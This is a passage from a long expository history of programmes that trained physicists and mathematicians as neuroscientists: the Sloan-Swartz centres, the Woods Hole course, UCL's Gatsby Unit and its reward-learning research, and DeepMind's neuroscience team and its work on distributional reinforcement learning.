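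Sloan renewed the grants in 1997 for another three years. It prefers to start programmes and move on, so Cohen looked for another funder and persuaded Jerome Swartz, an engineer who created the handheld barcode scanner. Swartz's foundation became co-sponsor in 2000. The only entry under theoretical neurobiology in the Sloan Foundation's *2004 Annual Report* (2004) is a $16,000 grant for a workshop. The Swartz Foundation eventually supported six more centres, at the University of California, San Diego, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Columbia, Yale, Harvard and Princeton, and paid for individual fellows elsewhere.

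The programme had funded more than 100 postdoctoral fellows by the time the foundation closed it in 2025, citing "financial constraints". The foundation's annual income had been negative since 2012. Sloan had planned its exit and found a successor, but nobody did the same for Swartz.

### Why the fellow held the money

An experimentalist who pays a postdoc from a research grant has to deliver the results promised in that grant. Paul Miller, a physicist by training who is an alumnus of the Brandeis centre and now directs it, told The Transmitter that such an employer needs someone who will be productive at once. A physicist who has never seen a neural recording won't be productive that soon, but if the fellowship pays the salary, the fellow can spend the first months learning biology while the laboratory commits little more than a desk and some of its members' time.

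Ann Kennedy, now at the Scripps Research Institute, says David Anderson took her into his laboratory at Caltech partly because the fellowship let him try things out without risking his own funds. Since her money was not tied to an experimental grant, she also had "a little room to breathe and think about things in the abstract". Dayan had probably been in a similar position at Salk.

Newcomers could learn the facts of biology from lectures, but Eve Marder, the founding director of the Brandeis centre, also wanted fellows to acquire a good biologist's intuition and combine it with a physicist's mathematical tools. Montague had supplied that kind of intuition at Salk when he objected to Hebb's rule. Theorists who work among experimentalists hear such objections before they spend a year on the wrong model.

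The centres also tried to keep fellows from becoming isolated. Fellows and directors met for four days each summer, at a different centre each time, where the fellows presented unfinished work and the directors compared notes. Xiao-Jing Wang of New York University remembers arguments about the nature of working memory. Swartz sat in the front row with index cards in his shirt pocket, some already filled with questions. Between meetings the centres held their own seminars. The Salk Institute's *Sloan-Swartz Center for Theoretical Neurobiology Chalk Talk Series* for 2001–02 opened with a talk by a theoretical physicist from Groningen, "From String Theory to Consciousness", and later covered monkey cortex, synapses and free will.

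Nearly everyone who gives these accounts directed a centre or held a fellowship and then stayed in neuroscience. They can explain well how the arrangement worked, but are less able to judge how often it failed.

### What became of the fellows

The most useful public record of careers is Brandeis University's *Distinguished Alumni of the Swartz Center at Brandeis*, which lists 31 people. Most are professors or heads of research groups, in departments ranging from biology to mathematics and in countries such as Brazil, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A few work elsewhere, including an engineer at the chip company Qualcomm and a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories.

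Brandeis chose these 31 people because they had done well, and it does not give the total number of trainees it supported. Thirty-one successes would be a remarkable result from 40 trainees but only a respectable one from 100. The list also omits most former trainees who left research, the group a funder would most want to ask about.

The Swartz Foundation (2003) counted more than 65 people at that year's meeting, including 14 alumni with regular academic posts, and noted that almost all the theorists at Cold Spring Harbor had come through the programme. The foundation invited those alumni because they had such posts, so the figures don't provide a success rate. There is also no comparison group, and some of these physicists would have moved into neuroscience anyway, as Sejnowski had done long before the fellowships existed. The evidence does show that embedding turned dozens of physicists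 into neuroscientists whom biology departments wanted to hire.

### Four weeks at Woods Hole

In the lecture *The Deep Learning Revolution*, Sejnowski (2018) dates his transition from theoretical physicist to neuroscientist to a ten-week summer course in neurobiology he took forty years earlier at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. In 1988, James Bower and Christof Koch of Caltech started a shorter course there, Methods in Computational Neuroscience, for people who wanted to build models.

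Bower and Koch (1992), in *Training in Methods in Computational Neuroscience*, describe the fifth year. They admitted 23 of 37 applicants, and all 23 accepted. Eighteen were graduate students, in subjects including electrical engineering, mathematics, physiology and biology. For four weeks the class attended lectures on how single neurons carry current, how small circuits generate rhythms and how the visual system develops, with tutorials in linear algebra, probability and information theory for those who needed them. Stevens lectured on how synapses strengthen. Each student had a workstation and built a simulation, with a teaching assistant available from noon to midnight.

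The plan for 1993 paired experiments with models. One lecturer would present the evidence on how the spinal cord of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, produces swimming, and a mathematician would then present a model of the cord as a chain of coupled oscillators. In the discussion afterwards, students could question both speakers and decide for themselves whether the model worked.

In a frank report on her project, an electrical engineer from Australia wrote that she had come with unrealistic expectations and had produced nothing useful, but now understood how much one has to know about a particular neural system before simulating it. In four weeks, an outsider can probably learn what the questions are and whom to ask, which is closer to interactional expertise than to the ability to contribute.

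The course cost students only $1,500 in 1993, including room and board, but it was expensive to run. Bower and Koch received money from two federal agencies and a private programme, and workstations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars from Sun Microsystems. The organisers later told the US National Institutes of Health in a grant abstract reproduced by Grantome that a university could hardly copy the course, because no single campus could assemble so many leading visitors.

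Some students went on to distinguished careers. Winrich Freiwald, in the class of 1992, later shared a Kavli Prize for work on how the brain recognises faces. A class photograph posted by the Fairhall Lab, whose head co-directed the course until 2012, includes Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons. The month-long course on Cape Cod selected promising people, so their later achievements are weak evidence of its effect.

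Nishi (2016) reports that 99% of 612 alumni who responded to a survey covering the laboratory's courses in all subjects called the experience transformative or highly worthwhile. Only 56% of those surveyed replied, but even if none of the others agreed, more than half of the whole group would have given one of those ratings. The survey measured satisfaction and confidence, not whether alumni could do research in a second field.

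The two routes worked well together. Emilio Salinas came to the 1992 course as a biophysics student from Mexico, later trained at the Brandeis centre and became a professor of neurobiology. Mark Goldman took the course in 1997, also trained at Brandeis, and returned to Woods Hole to co-direct it for five years. The course let people like them try the subject for a summer before deciding whether to spend years on it.

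### Little work on reward

The network trained theorists of the brain in general, and few of them seem to have worked on reinforcement learning. The Swartz Foundation's *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology* presents four themes as successes: how neurons adjust their sensitivity, how they encode information, how they respond to natural scenes, and short-term memory.

The programmes of the summer meetings suggest the same. None of the 40 talks in 2003 has reward or dopamine in its title. The Swartz Foundation's *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology Annual Summer Meeting 2004* (2004) lists one such talk among 42, Alireza Soltani's "Reward based decision making". The Swartz Center for Computational Neuroscience's *Sloan-Swartz Centers 2012 Annual Meeting* (2012) lists none among 47, though one speaker discussed how adult birds learn song by trial and error. Titles are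 a crude measure and three meetings are a small sample, but one talk in 129 is very few for years in which the prediction-error theory was reshaping dopamine research. At Woods Hole, no 1992 lecture had reward in its title either.

Rao's work with Sejnowski on TD learning was an exception. Dayan gave the network a talk on reinforcement learning and dopamine, *Computational neuromodulation*, but as an invited speaker from the Gatsby Unit. The dopamine theory itself cannot be credited to the network, because Dayan and Montague had both left Salk by the time Sloan opened its centres.

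The host laboratories are the most likely explanation. Fellows learned biology from their hosts, many of whom studied vision, hearing or movement. The foundation itself remarked that the meeting usually concentrated on the primary visual cortex. Someone who wants embedding to produce work on a particular question should therefore probably choose laboratories suited to that question before choosing fellows.

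The programme also brought fellows into neuroscience without asking them to take anything back to their original fields. Its stated aim was to make theory integral to neuroscience, and it measured success by posts in neuroscience departments. A physicist who became an excellent neuroscientist and never published in physics again counted as a complete success. The centres therefore provide good evidence on how to move people into a science, but weak evidence on how to create a two-way exchange.

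### Whether the work was finished

Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thinks the programme had largely achieved its original goals before it closed. In the 1990s he often heard neuroscientists complain that theorists were out of touch with the data, but now he very rarely does. He compares his sadness at the closure to that of seeing one's children leave for college. His own institution had a Swartz centre, so he had some reason to argue instead that the money was still essential.

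Other evidence supports him. The 2020 review *Computational neuroscience* notes that Columbia, New York University and Stanford have each recruited five or six theorists, where a top university once had only one. Stanford never had a Sloan or Swartz centre, which suggests the field was by then growing without the programme's help. At Woods Hole, the organisers used to admit half their students from computational backgrounds and half from experimental ones. About a third now arrive with both, according to the Simons Foundation's *Teaching Computational Neuroscience Across the Globe* (2017).

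The fellows' backgrounds also changed. Several of those listed in the University of Washington's *Former Swartz Postdoctoral Fellows* already had doctorates in theoretical neuroscience or had trained with leading theorists such as Sejnowski. By then the foundation was often supporting people who had already moved into neuroscience or had started there.

Zador therefore seems right about the founding purpose. The closure removed time and independence, which Kennedy valued and says are rare. A young physicist who wants to move into neuroscience now has to win another fellowship or persuade an experimentalist to take on the risk, and Zador points out that this comes amid deep cuts to American science funding. The Woods Hole course is still running, and CNSorg (2026) carried this summer's call for applications, but the course lasts only four weeks.

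## Running a unit that trains students in both fields: the Gatsby Unit

In 1998, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, a British charity set up in 1967 by the businessman and politician David Sainsbury, gathered theorists in their own unit at University College London (UCL), with a theorist as director, and fully funded it. This was nearly the opposite of Sloan's approach, which placed newcomers in laboratories led by experimentalists. The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit has trained doctoral students in both machine learning and theoretical neuroscience ever since. Peter Dayan worked there for its first twenty years, and he and the people around him developed much of the later theory of reward learning.

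### Four founders and £10 million

UCL already had strong experimental neuroscience. In January, Hinde (1998) reported in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* that the new unit would give those groups theoretical support and had recruited its first four scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who would direct the unit, and Zoubin Ghahramani came from Toronto, Dayan from MIT, and Li Zhaoping from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

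All four had moved between fields before they arrived. Hinton had a first degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in AI. Ghahramani had written his thesis on how people control their movements and was moving into statistical machine learning. Li had trained with the physicist John Hopfield and modelled the sense of smell. The unit therefore started with people who could already teach both fields.

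Hinton had left Britain in 1982 because hardly anyone there could get paid simply to study how the brain computes. "You had to pretend to be doing something else", he told Hague, a journalist who interviewed him at the launch and asked what had brought him back. The foundation had pledged £10 million over ten years, with no pressure for quick applications.

At the opening, Times Higher Education reported that the unit would employ 100 scientists. The budget could never have supported that number:

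£10,000,000 ÷ (10 years × 100 scientists) = £10,000 per scientist per year

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* puts the unit's size at about 35 people: five faculty, ten postdocs, fifteen research students and five support staff. The foundation's figures are higher, at 50 or 60. Even with 60 people, the unit is small enough for everyone to know what everyone else is working on, which would be difficult with 100 scientists.

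Hinton directed the unit from July 1998 to September 2001, according to the University of Toronto, and then returned to Canada. Dayan took over and ran it until 2017.

### What core funding buys

Core funding is long-term money for a whole unit, not tied to a particular project. According to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuroscience*, the unit's grant covers researchers, shared facilities, technical and support staff, and overheads. The foundation copied the method from the Sainsbury Laboratory in Norwich, a plant disease laboratory it has supported since 1987.

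Professors, postdocs and students at the Gatsby Unit can all draw on the same long-term grant, whereas a Sloan fellow had only an independent salary. A supervisor can therefore start a student on an odd question without first persuading a funding panel that it will work. The unit does not teach undergraduate or master's students. Orbanz (2021), in *PhD positions at the Gatsby Unit*, describes it as more like one large research group, loosely divided into subgroups, than a university department.

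This freedom now costs more to fund. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Annual Report* (2025) lists £5.33 million due to the unit in 2025/26, or about £107,000 for each of its 50 people. The original £1 million a year would be roughly £2 million in today's money, so the grant has more than doubled in real terms. It is still much smaller than the £32.6 million due that year to the experimental centre next door, though some of that is probably for a new building.

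The unit does not have to apply for grants frequently. Instead, a committee of outside experts reviews the whole unit about every five years, and the foundation then decides whether to renew its funding. The fourth review was in 2021. The next was held jointly with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's in the year to April 2025, perhaps earlier than usual so that one committee could see both. The Wellcome Trust's *Sainsbury Wellcome Centre Core Grant Renewal* (2025) records that a joint site-visit committee approved the trust's £35 million for the centre over five years.

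A theorist who spends three years on a model that fails can survive a review of the whole unit if colleagues have done well. The reviewers also judge the unit's collaborations, which a panel assessing a single project has little reason to do. The foundation reports that the latest committee praised the unit's "collaborative ethos" and its breadth. Every review so far has ended in renewal, so outsiders can't tell how poor the work would have to be for the foundation to stop funding the unit.

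The unit's obvious weakness is its dependence on one donor. In the year to April 2025, the foundation spent £53.9 million more than it received, and its endowment fell from £520.2 million to £466.3 million. New gifts from Sainsbury made up £73.1 million of its £95.5 million income. The foundation keeps at least three years' worth of grants in cash or similar holdings, a protection the Swartz fellows lacked, so the unit would have time to look for another funder.

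### Taking the doctorate apart

The unit chooses its doctoral students mainly for their mathematics. Dayan (2001), in *Gatsby Unit research positions*, asked for "a strong analytical background and a keen interest in neuroscience", and for doctoral applicants' courses and grades. Sahani (2020), in *Gatsby Unit PhD Programme*, asked for a "very strong" mathematical background, and by then an interest in machine learning, without neuroscience, was enough. Applicants' first degrees can be in anything from physics to cognitive psychology.

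Hague gave the usual reason at the launch: most neuroscientists lack advanced mathematics. A capable mathematician can learn the main facts about a neural circuit in a year, but few biologists could learn ten years of mathematics in that time. The rule also excludes people who might have been good at the work if they had been taught mathematics earlier. The unit now runs a summer school in mathematics, the Gatsby Bridging Programme, partly for students from underrepresented groups. In the programme's latest year, 852 people applied for 39 places.

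Students spend most of the first year in courses. A four-day public tutorial that the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit held in 1999 shows how its founders thought the subject should be taught. They began with methods from statistics, computer science and physics: models that can be solved exactly, approximations for those that cannot, and models of data that change over time. They then covered single cells, networks and the ways connections change, leaving reinforcement learning and neuromodulators for the last afternoon. Students taught in this order learn what a learning algorithm is for before they study the dopamine theory.

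The doctorate has kept that emphasis on methods and added more biology. First-year students now take machine learning, theoretical neuroscience and systems neuroscience (the study of how circuits of cells produce behaviour), then choose a main field. *Gatsby Unit PhD programme (Theoretical Neuroscience and Machine Learning)* (Sahani, 2018) describes a four-year doctorate in one of the two fields with "minor emphasis" in the other. *2025 Gatsby Unit PhD Programme* (Lin, 2025) uses almost the same terms, though a thesis may also span both.

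| Year of the notice | Background and interests required | Training described |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Strong analytical background; neuroscience | Research in the unit, with links to UCL's experimental groups |
| 2015 | Strong analytical background; neuroscience, machine learning or both | Four years, the first of them intensive instruction in both fields |
| 2018 | Strong quantitative background; either field or both | A major and a minor, with some teaching by neighbouring centres |
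| 2025 | Very strong mathematics; either field or both | First-year courses in both fields and in systems neuroscience |
| 2025, joint doctorate | Strong mathematics; neuroscience | The same three subjects, with equal emphasis on theorists and experimentalists |

Activities outside the courses probably matter as much. Prospects' *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* lists weekly research talks, reading groups, and journal clubs, where members analyse a recent paper. It adds that all the academic staff support each student, not only the supervisor. A student working on kernel methods, a branch of statistics, therefore hears every week what the neuroscientists find convincing, and has to explain kernels to them.

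The unit has long offered full funding to students of any nationality. Until 2021, British research councils reserved most of their full studentships for people already settled in the country, so the unit could choose from a much wider field of mathematicians. It offered students starting in 2016 a tax-free £20,500 a year (Dayan, *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, PhD Programme*), which had risen to £24,000 by 2021.

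### Moving in beside the experimenters

The unit spent its first seventeen years in Queen Square, among UCL's neurologists and brain-imaging groups. In 2015 it moved less than a mile to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's new building, where about 200 scientists and support staff study neural circuits, mostly in mice. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* describes the unit as centrally located in the building and connected to the laboratories and shared discussion spaces.

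The clearest change was in teaching. Students from the two centres now take a first-year lecture course together, with theorists and experimentalists taking turns to teach it, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Why study at SWC?*. The centre's students also take a practical course in which they build a two-photon microscope, used to image living tissue, and set up a system that records from the brain through 1,000 channels. Gatsby students don't have to take the practical course, so they learn what experimentalists know without learning how to do the experiments.

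The Gatsby Unit and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre (SWC) then began offering joint posts. The SWC's *Joint GCNU and SWC Research Fellow in Neuroscience* (2019) offered three years of funding, with a possible two more, and a choice of mentors from both centres. Andrew Saxe, who studies the mathematics of learning in brains and artificial networks, now leads a group that belongs to both.

In September 2024, *GCNU-SWC Joint PhD Programme 2025* (Lin, 2024) announced a joint doctorate to "bridge the gap between theory and experiments". The two centres had by then shared a building for nine years, so the creation of a new degree suggests that proximity alone had not closed the gap. Applicants still need strong mathematics, so the programme does more to turn theorists towards experiments than to turn experimenters into theorists.

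At the two centres' symposium this summer, Agostina Palmigiano of the Gatsby Unit presented a theory of why stimulating a group of neurons with similar preferences can reduce activity in a circuit. Her model attributes the effect to one class of inhibitory cells, and experimentalists in the same building will test it. The foundation paid for the building in the hope of this kind of collaboration. But the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Asking hard questions* (2026) also reports that a guest speaker, Dan Goodman of Imperial College London, thought the connection between theory and experiment was too shallow in many cases across the field. The two directors announced more posts to link their centres.

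### Reward learning in Queen Square

The unit's best-known work with experimenters came before the move, when it was at 17 Queen Square and UCL's Functional Imaging Laboratory was at number 12. The psychiatrist Ray Dolan studied emotion and decisions there, and Karl Friston had developed the statistical methods that most laboratories used to analyse brain scans. Dayan gave them a precise account of what to look for in the results of their experiments. Montague also stayed in touch and gave the first talk at the unit's 1999 symposium.

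Nobody could put electrodes into healthy volunteers to repeat Schultz's monkey experiments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. It cannot detect a burst in a single dopamine neuron. But a TD model predicts the size of the error at every moment of an experiment, so the group could turn the problem round:

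1. Run the model through the same sequence of cues and rewards that the volunteer experienced, and record δ at each step.
2. Blur and delay that series to match the way blood flow responds.
3. Use regression to find the places in the brain where the measured signal rises and falls with the result.

*Temporal Difference Models and Reward-Related Learning in the Human Brain* (O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues, 2003) reported brain scans of volunteers learning that a visual cue predicted a pleasant taste. As the theory requires, a signal moved from the taste to the cue. It appeared in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and in the ventral striatum, the lower part of a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Montague's group in Houston published a similar finding in the same issue of *Neuron*. A commentary on both papers, *Principles of pleasure prediction* (2003), ranked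 them among the strongest evidence so far that the dopamine theory applied to people.

The next experiment depended more heavily on reinforcement learning. In a design called actor–critic, a program splits learning into two parts. The critic learns how much reward to expect, and the actor learns which action to prefer. Both learn from the same error:

critic: V(t) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(t), with each weight w changing in proportion to δ

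actor: change in preference for the chosen action = α × δ

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if cue i is present at time t and 0 otherwise. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, a later study that used the group's model, describes the critic's part in this form.

O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, looked for the two parts in the brain. Volunteers chose between two pictures, one of which was more likely to bring fruit juice. In a matched task, they saw the same kinds of picture and still got juice, but a computer made the choices and the volunteers only pressed a button to report them.

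For example, suppose one picture brings juice 60% of the time and the other 30%, and the volunteer now chooses the better one on 80% of trials. The critic should then predict an average of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 drops of juice per trial.

| Outcome | Error | Critic's use of it | Actor's use of it when the volunteer chooses | Actor's use of it when the computer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
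| Juice | 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 | Expect more | Prefer that picture more | None |
| No juice | 0 − 0.54 = −0.54 | Expect less | Prefer that picture less | None |

The ventral striatum followed the error in both tasks, as a region that does the critic's job should, while the dorsal striatum, above it, followed the error only when the volunteers were choosing, as expected for the actor's job. O'Doherty and colleagues cautiously called the two roles "partly dissociable". Dayan was the only one of the six authors from the Gatsby Unit, and the others worked at the imaging laboratory.

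Neither side would probably have designed this study alone. Psychologists had long distinguished learning about outcomes from learning about actions, but the actor–critic model gave each a signal that researchers could look for with a regression. The group then applied the method to pain. In *Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans*, by Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues, people learned chains in which one cue predicted a second, which predicted pain. Rescorla and Wagner's rule cannot explain such chains, so the chains test TD learning better than a single cue does.

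Later work has complicated these findings. In *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum* (2011), Klein-Flügge, Hunt, Dolan and colleagues varied both the size and the timing of rewards. Activity in the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, behaved as TD learning predicts. Activity in the ventral striatum instead followed only the timing, which was what the volunteers needed for the task. In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (2017), even O'Doherty's own group (Colas, Pauli and colleagues) considered the exact form of the brain's algorithm unsettled. The early scans showed that something like a prediction error was visible in people, but they were less reliable about which region computes what.

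### Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv

Two of the most influential people to work with Dayan in London earned their doctorates elsewhere. Nathaniel Daw came as a postdoc after completing a computer science doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, with a thesis on models of dopamine. Yael Niv did much of her thesis research at the unit while she was a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Before that, in Tel Aviv, she had worked on simulated bees that foraged much like the Salk group's.

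In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan published a theory of how the brain chooses between habit and planning. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method such as TD learning stores how well each action has turned out. A model-based method stores what each action leads to and uses this to work out the best action when it has to choose. Model-free methods choose quickly but adapt slowly, while model-based methods adapt at once but need more computation. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has both and uses whichever is less uncertain. They took the distinction from computer science and drew their evidence from decades of experiments on rats.

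Daw moved to New York University but kept working with Dayan and Dolan. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave 17 people a task that separates the two methods. On each of 201 trials, a person chose one of two pictures. Each picture led to its own second pair of pictures on 70% of trials and to the other picture's pair on the remaining 30%. The person then chose from that second pair and might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly throughout the task.

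The informative trials are those on which someone wins after a rare transition. A model-free learner repeats the first choice because it led to a win, whereas a model-based learner switches because the other picture is more likely to lead back to the pair that produced the win. People's choices showed a mixture of the two. Brain scans showed that the error signal in the ventral striatum mixed the two methods in the same proportions as the person's choices, although most researchers had taken that signal to be purely model-free. Psychologists and psychiatrists have since used this "two-step" task widely, for example to study compulsive behaviour.

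Niv's best-known work in London, with Daw, Dayan and the psychologist Daphna Joel, was about how hard an animal works. TD learning explains which lever a rat presses but not how fast it presses. Niv's group treated speed as a choice with two costs. Acting after a delay τ costs C/τ in effort, since quick movements are tiring, and R × τ in lost opportunity, where R is the average rate of reward. The total is smallest when

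τ = √(C / R)

If rewards become four times as frequent, the best delay halves. The group proposed that the slow background level of dopamine signals R, the average reward rate, while brief bursts signal the prediction error. This would explain why animals with too little dopamine become sluggish even when they know what to do. Niv and Daw now each run a laboratory at Princeton University.

Both used computer science to change what neuroscientists study, and neuroscientists accept them as contributors. They have had much less influence on the design of learning machines.

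### How many people became fluent in both fields

According to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's *Call for applications* for 2026, more than 40% of its doctoral and postdoctoral alumni hold faculty posts, and about 30% do research or development in companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Two alumni, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at the unit and later founded DeepMind. The unit doesn't publish which fields its alumni publish in, so the 40% could include professors of statistics and neuroscience who have never worked in the other field.

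There seems to be no full count of people who publish in both fields. The eight people who taught the 1999 tutorial are a small but useful sample, because the unit chose them as teachers and so they weren't selected for their later success.

| Teacher in 1999 | Main field of later work |
|---|---|
| Peter Dayan | Both |
| Emo Todorov | Both: the theory of human movement, then the control of robots |
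| Geoffrey Hinton | Machine learning |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Machine learning |
| Sam Roweis | Machine learning |
| Hagai Attias | Machine learning, some of it for brain imaging |
| Li Zhaoping | Neuroscience, mainly vision |
| Carl van Vreeswijk | Neuroscience, mainly the theory of networks |

The count of two out of eight is rough, and someone else might put Attias or Hinton in the first group. Todorov is the clearest case of movement towards AI. He proposed an influential theory of how the brain controls movement, and later built MuJoCo, a physics simulator on which many reinforcement-learning researchers have tested their algorithms. But all eight arrived with doctorates from elsewhere, so the table is evidence about the unit's hiring, not its teaching.

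Most of the better-known doctoral graduates settled in one of the two fields. Angela Yu and Quentin Huys, both students of Dayan's, went into cognitive science and computational psychiatry respectively. Iain Murray and Richard Turner became professors of machine learning. Arthur Guez worked with Dayan and David Silver on planning algorithms, then joined DeepMind. These are only a few prominent graduates, and a proper test would check where every doctoral student has published.

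The pattern is roughly what a degree with a major and a minor would produce. Four years is about long enough to become a contributor in one field and to learn to follow the other well. It is therefore too strong to say that the unit made most of its students fluent in both fields, if fluency means being able to contribute to each. It is fairer to say that the unit employed a few people who could contribute to both and surrounded them with specialists who could understand them. Daw, Niv and the imaging groups all needed such an audience.

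### After Dayan

In 2018, Dayan left to become a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. According to the Royal Society, he works with experimentalists who use methods from brain imaging to optogenetics. Li Zhaoping also moved to Tübingen. Ghahramani had gone to Cambridge years earlier, and none of the four founders remained at the unit.

The unit continued under Maneesh Sahani, who works in both fields, and has since passed two reviews. This is an argument for giving core funding to a unit instead of to a famous director. But the funding did not ensure that reward learning remained a main subject there. None of the seven current faculty members focuses on it as Dayan did. Arthur Gretton, Peter Orbanz and the latest appointment, Leena Chennuru Vankadara, work mainly on machine learning, Peter Latham and Palmigiano work on theoretical neuroscience,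 and Sahani and Saxe work on both.

Dopamine research has continued at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, which does experimental work in the same building as the Gatsby Unit. Marcus Stephenson-Jones's group there recently found a dopamine signal that drives learning but carries no information about value, which the 1997 TD theory did not predict.

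## Running a neuroscience team inside an AI company: DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met in 2009 as postdoctoral researchers at the Gatsby Unit. Hassabis had designed computer games before earning a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at UCL, where he found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, also struggle to imagine new scenes. Legg came from AI and had written his thesis on how to define and measure machine intelligence. In 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, planning to build general-purpose learning machines by combining machine learning with systems neuroscience.

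Hassabis wanted DeepMind to borrow from neuroscience at the level of what a brain region represents and computes, without simulating individual cells. Engineers would be free to do the same computation in any way that worked. The TD error had connected reinforcement learning and neuroscience at this level in the 1990s.

In *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Stachenfeld, a neuroscientist who joined DeepMind after her doctorate, says that people often describe the company's plan too narrowly. DeepMind set out to "solve intelligence", and it saw neuroscience as one of several routes that might get there, though perhaps one that other groups lacked. Having several routes meant that the company could later leave one without giving up its purpose.

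Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, forty times what the Gatsby foundation had pledged to its unit for ten years.

### A bilingual staff

Matthew Botvinick came from Princeton in 2016 to lead DeepMind's neuroscience team. He had trained in medicine and psychiatry before moving into cognitive neuroscience, and he had already worked with researchers from both neuroscience and reinforcement learning. In 2009 he wrote a paper with Yael Niv and Andrew Barto about how the brain might learn whole routines as well as single actions.

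Stachenfeld recalls that Botvinick described his staff as "bilingual", and they published papers in both machine learning and neuroscience. When they studied the brain, they looked for questions that were also open problems in machine learning, such as continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones) and credit assignment (working out which of many earlier steps led to a reward).

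Much of the team's output had almost nothing to do with the brain. For her doctorate, Stachenfeld studied the hippocampus, which seems to represent places as similar if they lead to the same next place. At DeepMind she joined Peter Battaglia's group, which used graph neural networks (networks that represent a system as objects and the relations between them) to predict how particles and fluids move. She saw this as the machine-learning problem closest to her earlier work, since both involve relations and prediction. Her case suggests that neuroscientists more often brought the company useful habits of thought than mechanisms copied from the brain, though the benefit of those habits is nearly impossible to measure.

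Several staff members also held university posts. Botvinick had one at the Gatsby Unit, and his colleague Zeb Kurth-Nelson had one at a UCL centre for computational psychiatry that Ray Dolan co-directed. Stachenfeld officially spends one day a week at Columbia University, mainly advising students and postdocs. She finds small, conceptual projects easier there, and projects that need a very large model easier at DeepMind. To study what memory adds to learning, for instance, she can use a toy model at Columbia or, at DeepMind, a language model that looks things up in Wikipedia.

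A company can supply computing power that a university cannot. Stachenfeld also mentions that when a problem suits a company's goals, many people can work on it at once, with managers who divide it into parts and follow each part closely. But the work on dopamine probably benefited most from the neuroscientists having the inventors of new reinforcement-learning algorithms as colleagues, because the two groups could start a project together without first winning a grant. DeepMind's team still went to a university for the animal recordings it needed.

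### An algorithm for playing games

In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published a form of distributional reinforcement learning that greatly improved Atari-playing programs. Japanese researchers had worked on learning the spread of rewards in 2010, but DeepMind combined the idea with large neural networks. Dabney, a former doctoral student of Barto's, knew the older theory well.

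One of the simplest versions differs from ordinary TD learning in only two ways. It keeps many predictions of the same reward, and each prediction has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises:

if δ > 0, V changes by α⁺ × δ

if δ < 0, V changes by α⁻ × δ

The rule's behavior depends on the balance between the two rates, or the asymmetry, τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻). When τ is 0.5, the rule is ordinary TD learning. When τ is above 0.5, the prediction rises more than it falls for errors of the same size, so it ends up optimistic.

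Suppose a cue leads to a reward of either 0 or 10 at even odds. A prediction V stops drifting when the upward changes balance the downward ones:

τ × ½ × (10 − V) = (1 − τ) × ½ × V

which gives V = 10τ. Cells with asymmetries of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore settle on 2, 5 and 8.

| Asymmetry | Prediction | Error if the reward is 0 | Error if the reward is 5 | Error if the reward is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
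| 0.2 | 2 | −2 | +3 | +8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | −8 | −3 | +2 |

If the experimenter now gives a reward of 5, every error is 0 in the standard account, because every cell predicts 5. In the distributional account the errors are +3, 0 and −3, so one cell should fire more than usual and another less in response to the same drop of juice. The differences between the three predictions also show that the reward varies, which an average cannot show. If the cue had always brought exactly 5, all three would have settled on 5. Statisticians call predictions like these expectiles, and a large enough set of them describes the whole distribution.

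Learning the spread of rewards seems to help a program mainly by training its network to distinguish more features of its surroundings, even if the program still picks the action with the best average, as DeepMind's Atari program did. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, using pictures of birds and dogs. A bird always brought a reward of 1, while a dog brought −1 or 3 at even odds, so both were worth 1 on average. A network that learned only averages did not need to distinguish them to predict rewards. After 1,000 rounds, the researchers changed the task so that a dog always brought 3. The network that had learned the spread adjusted much faster than the one that had learned only averages, because it could already distinguish dogs from birds. Most of this advantage disappeared when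 the researchers switched to pictures of aeroplanes and ships after the first 1,000 rounds instead.

### Forty neurons from Harvard

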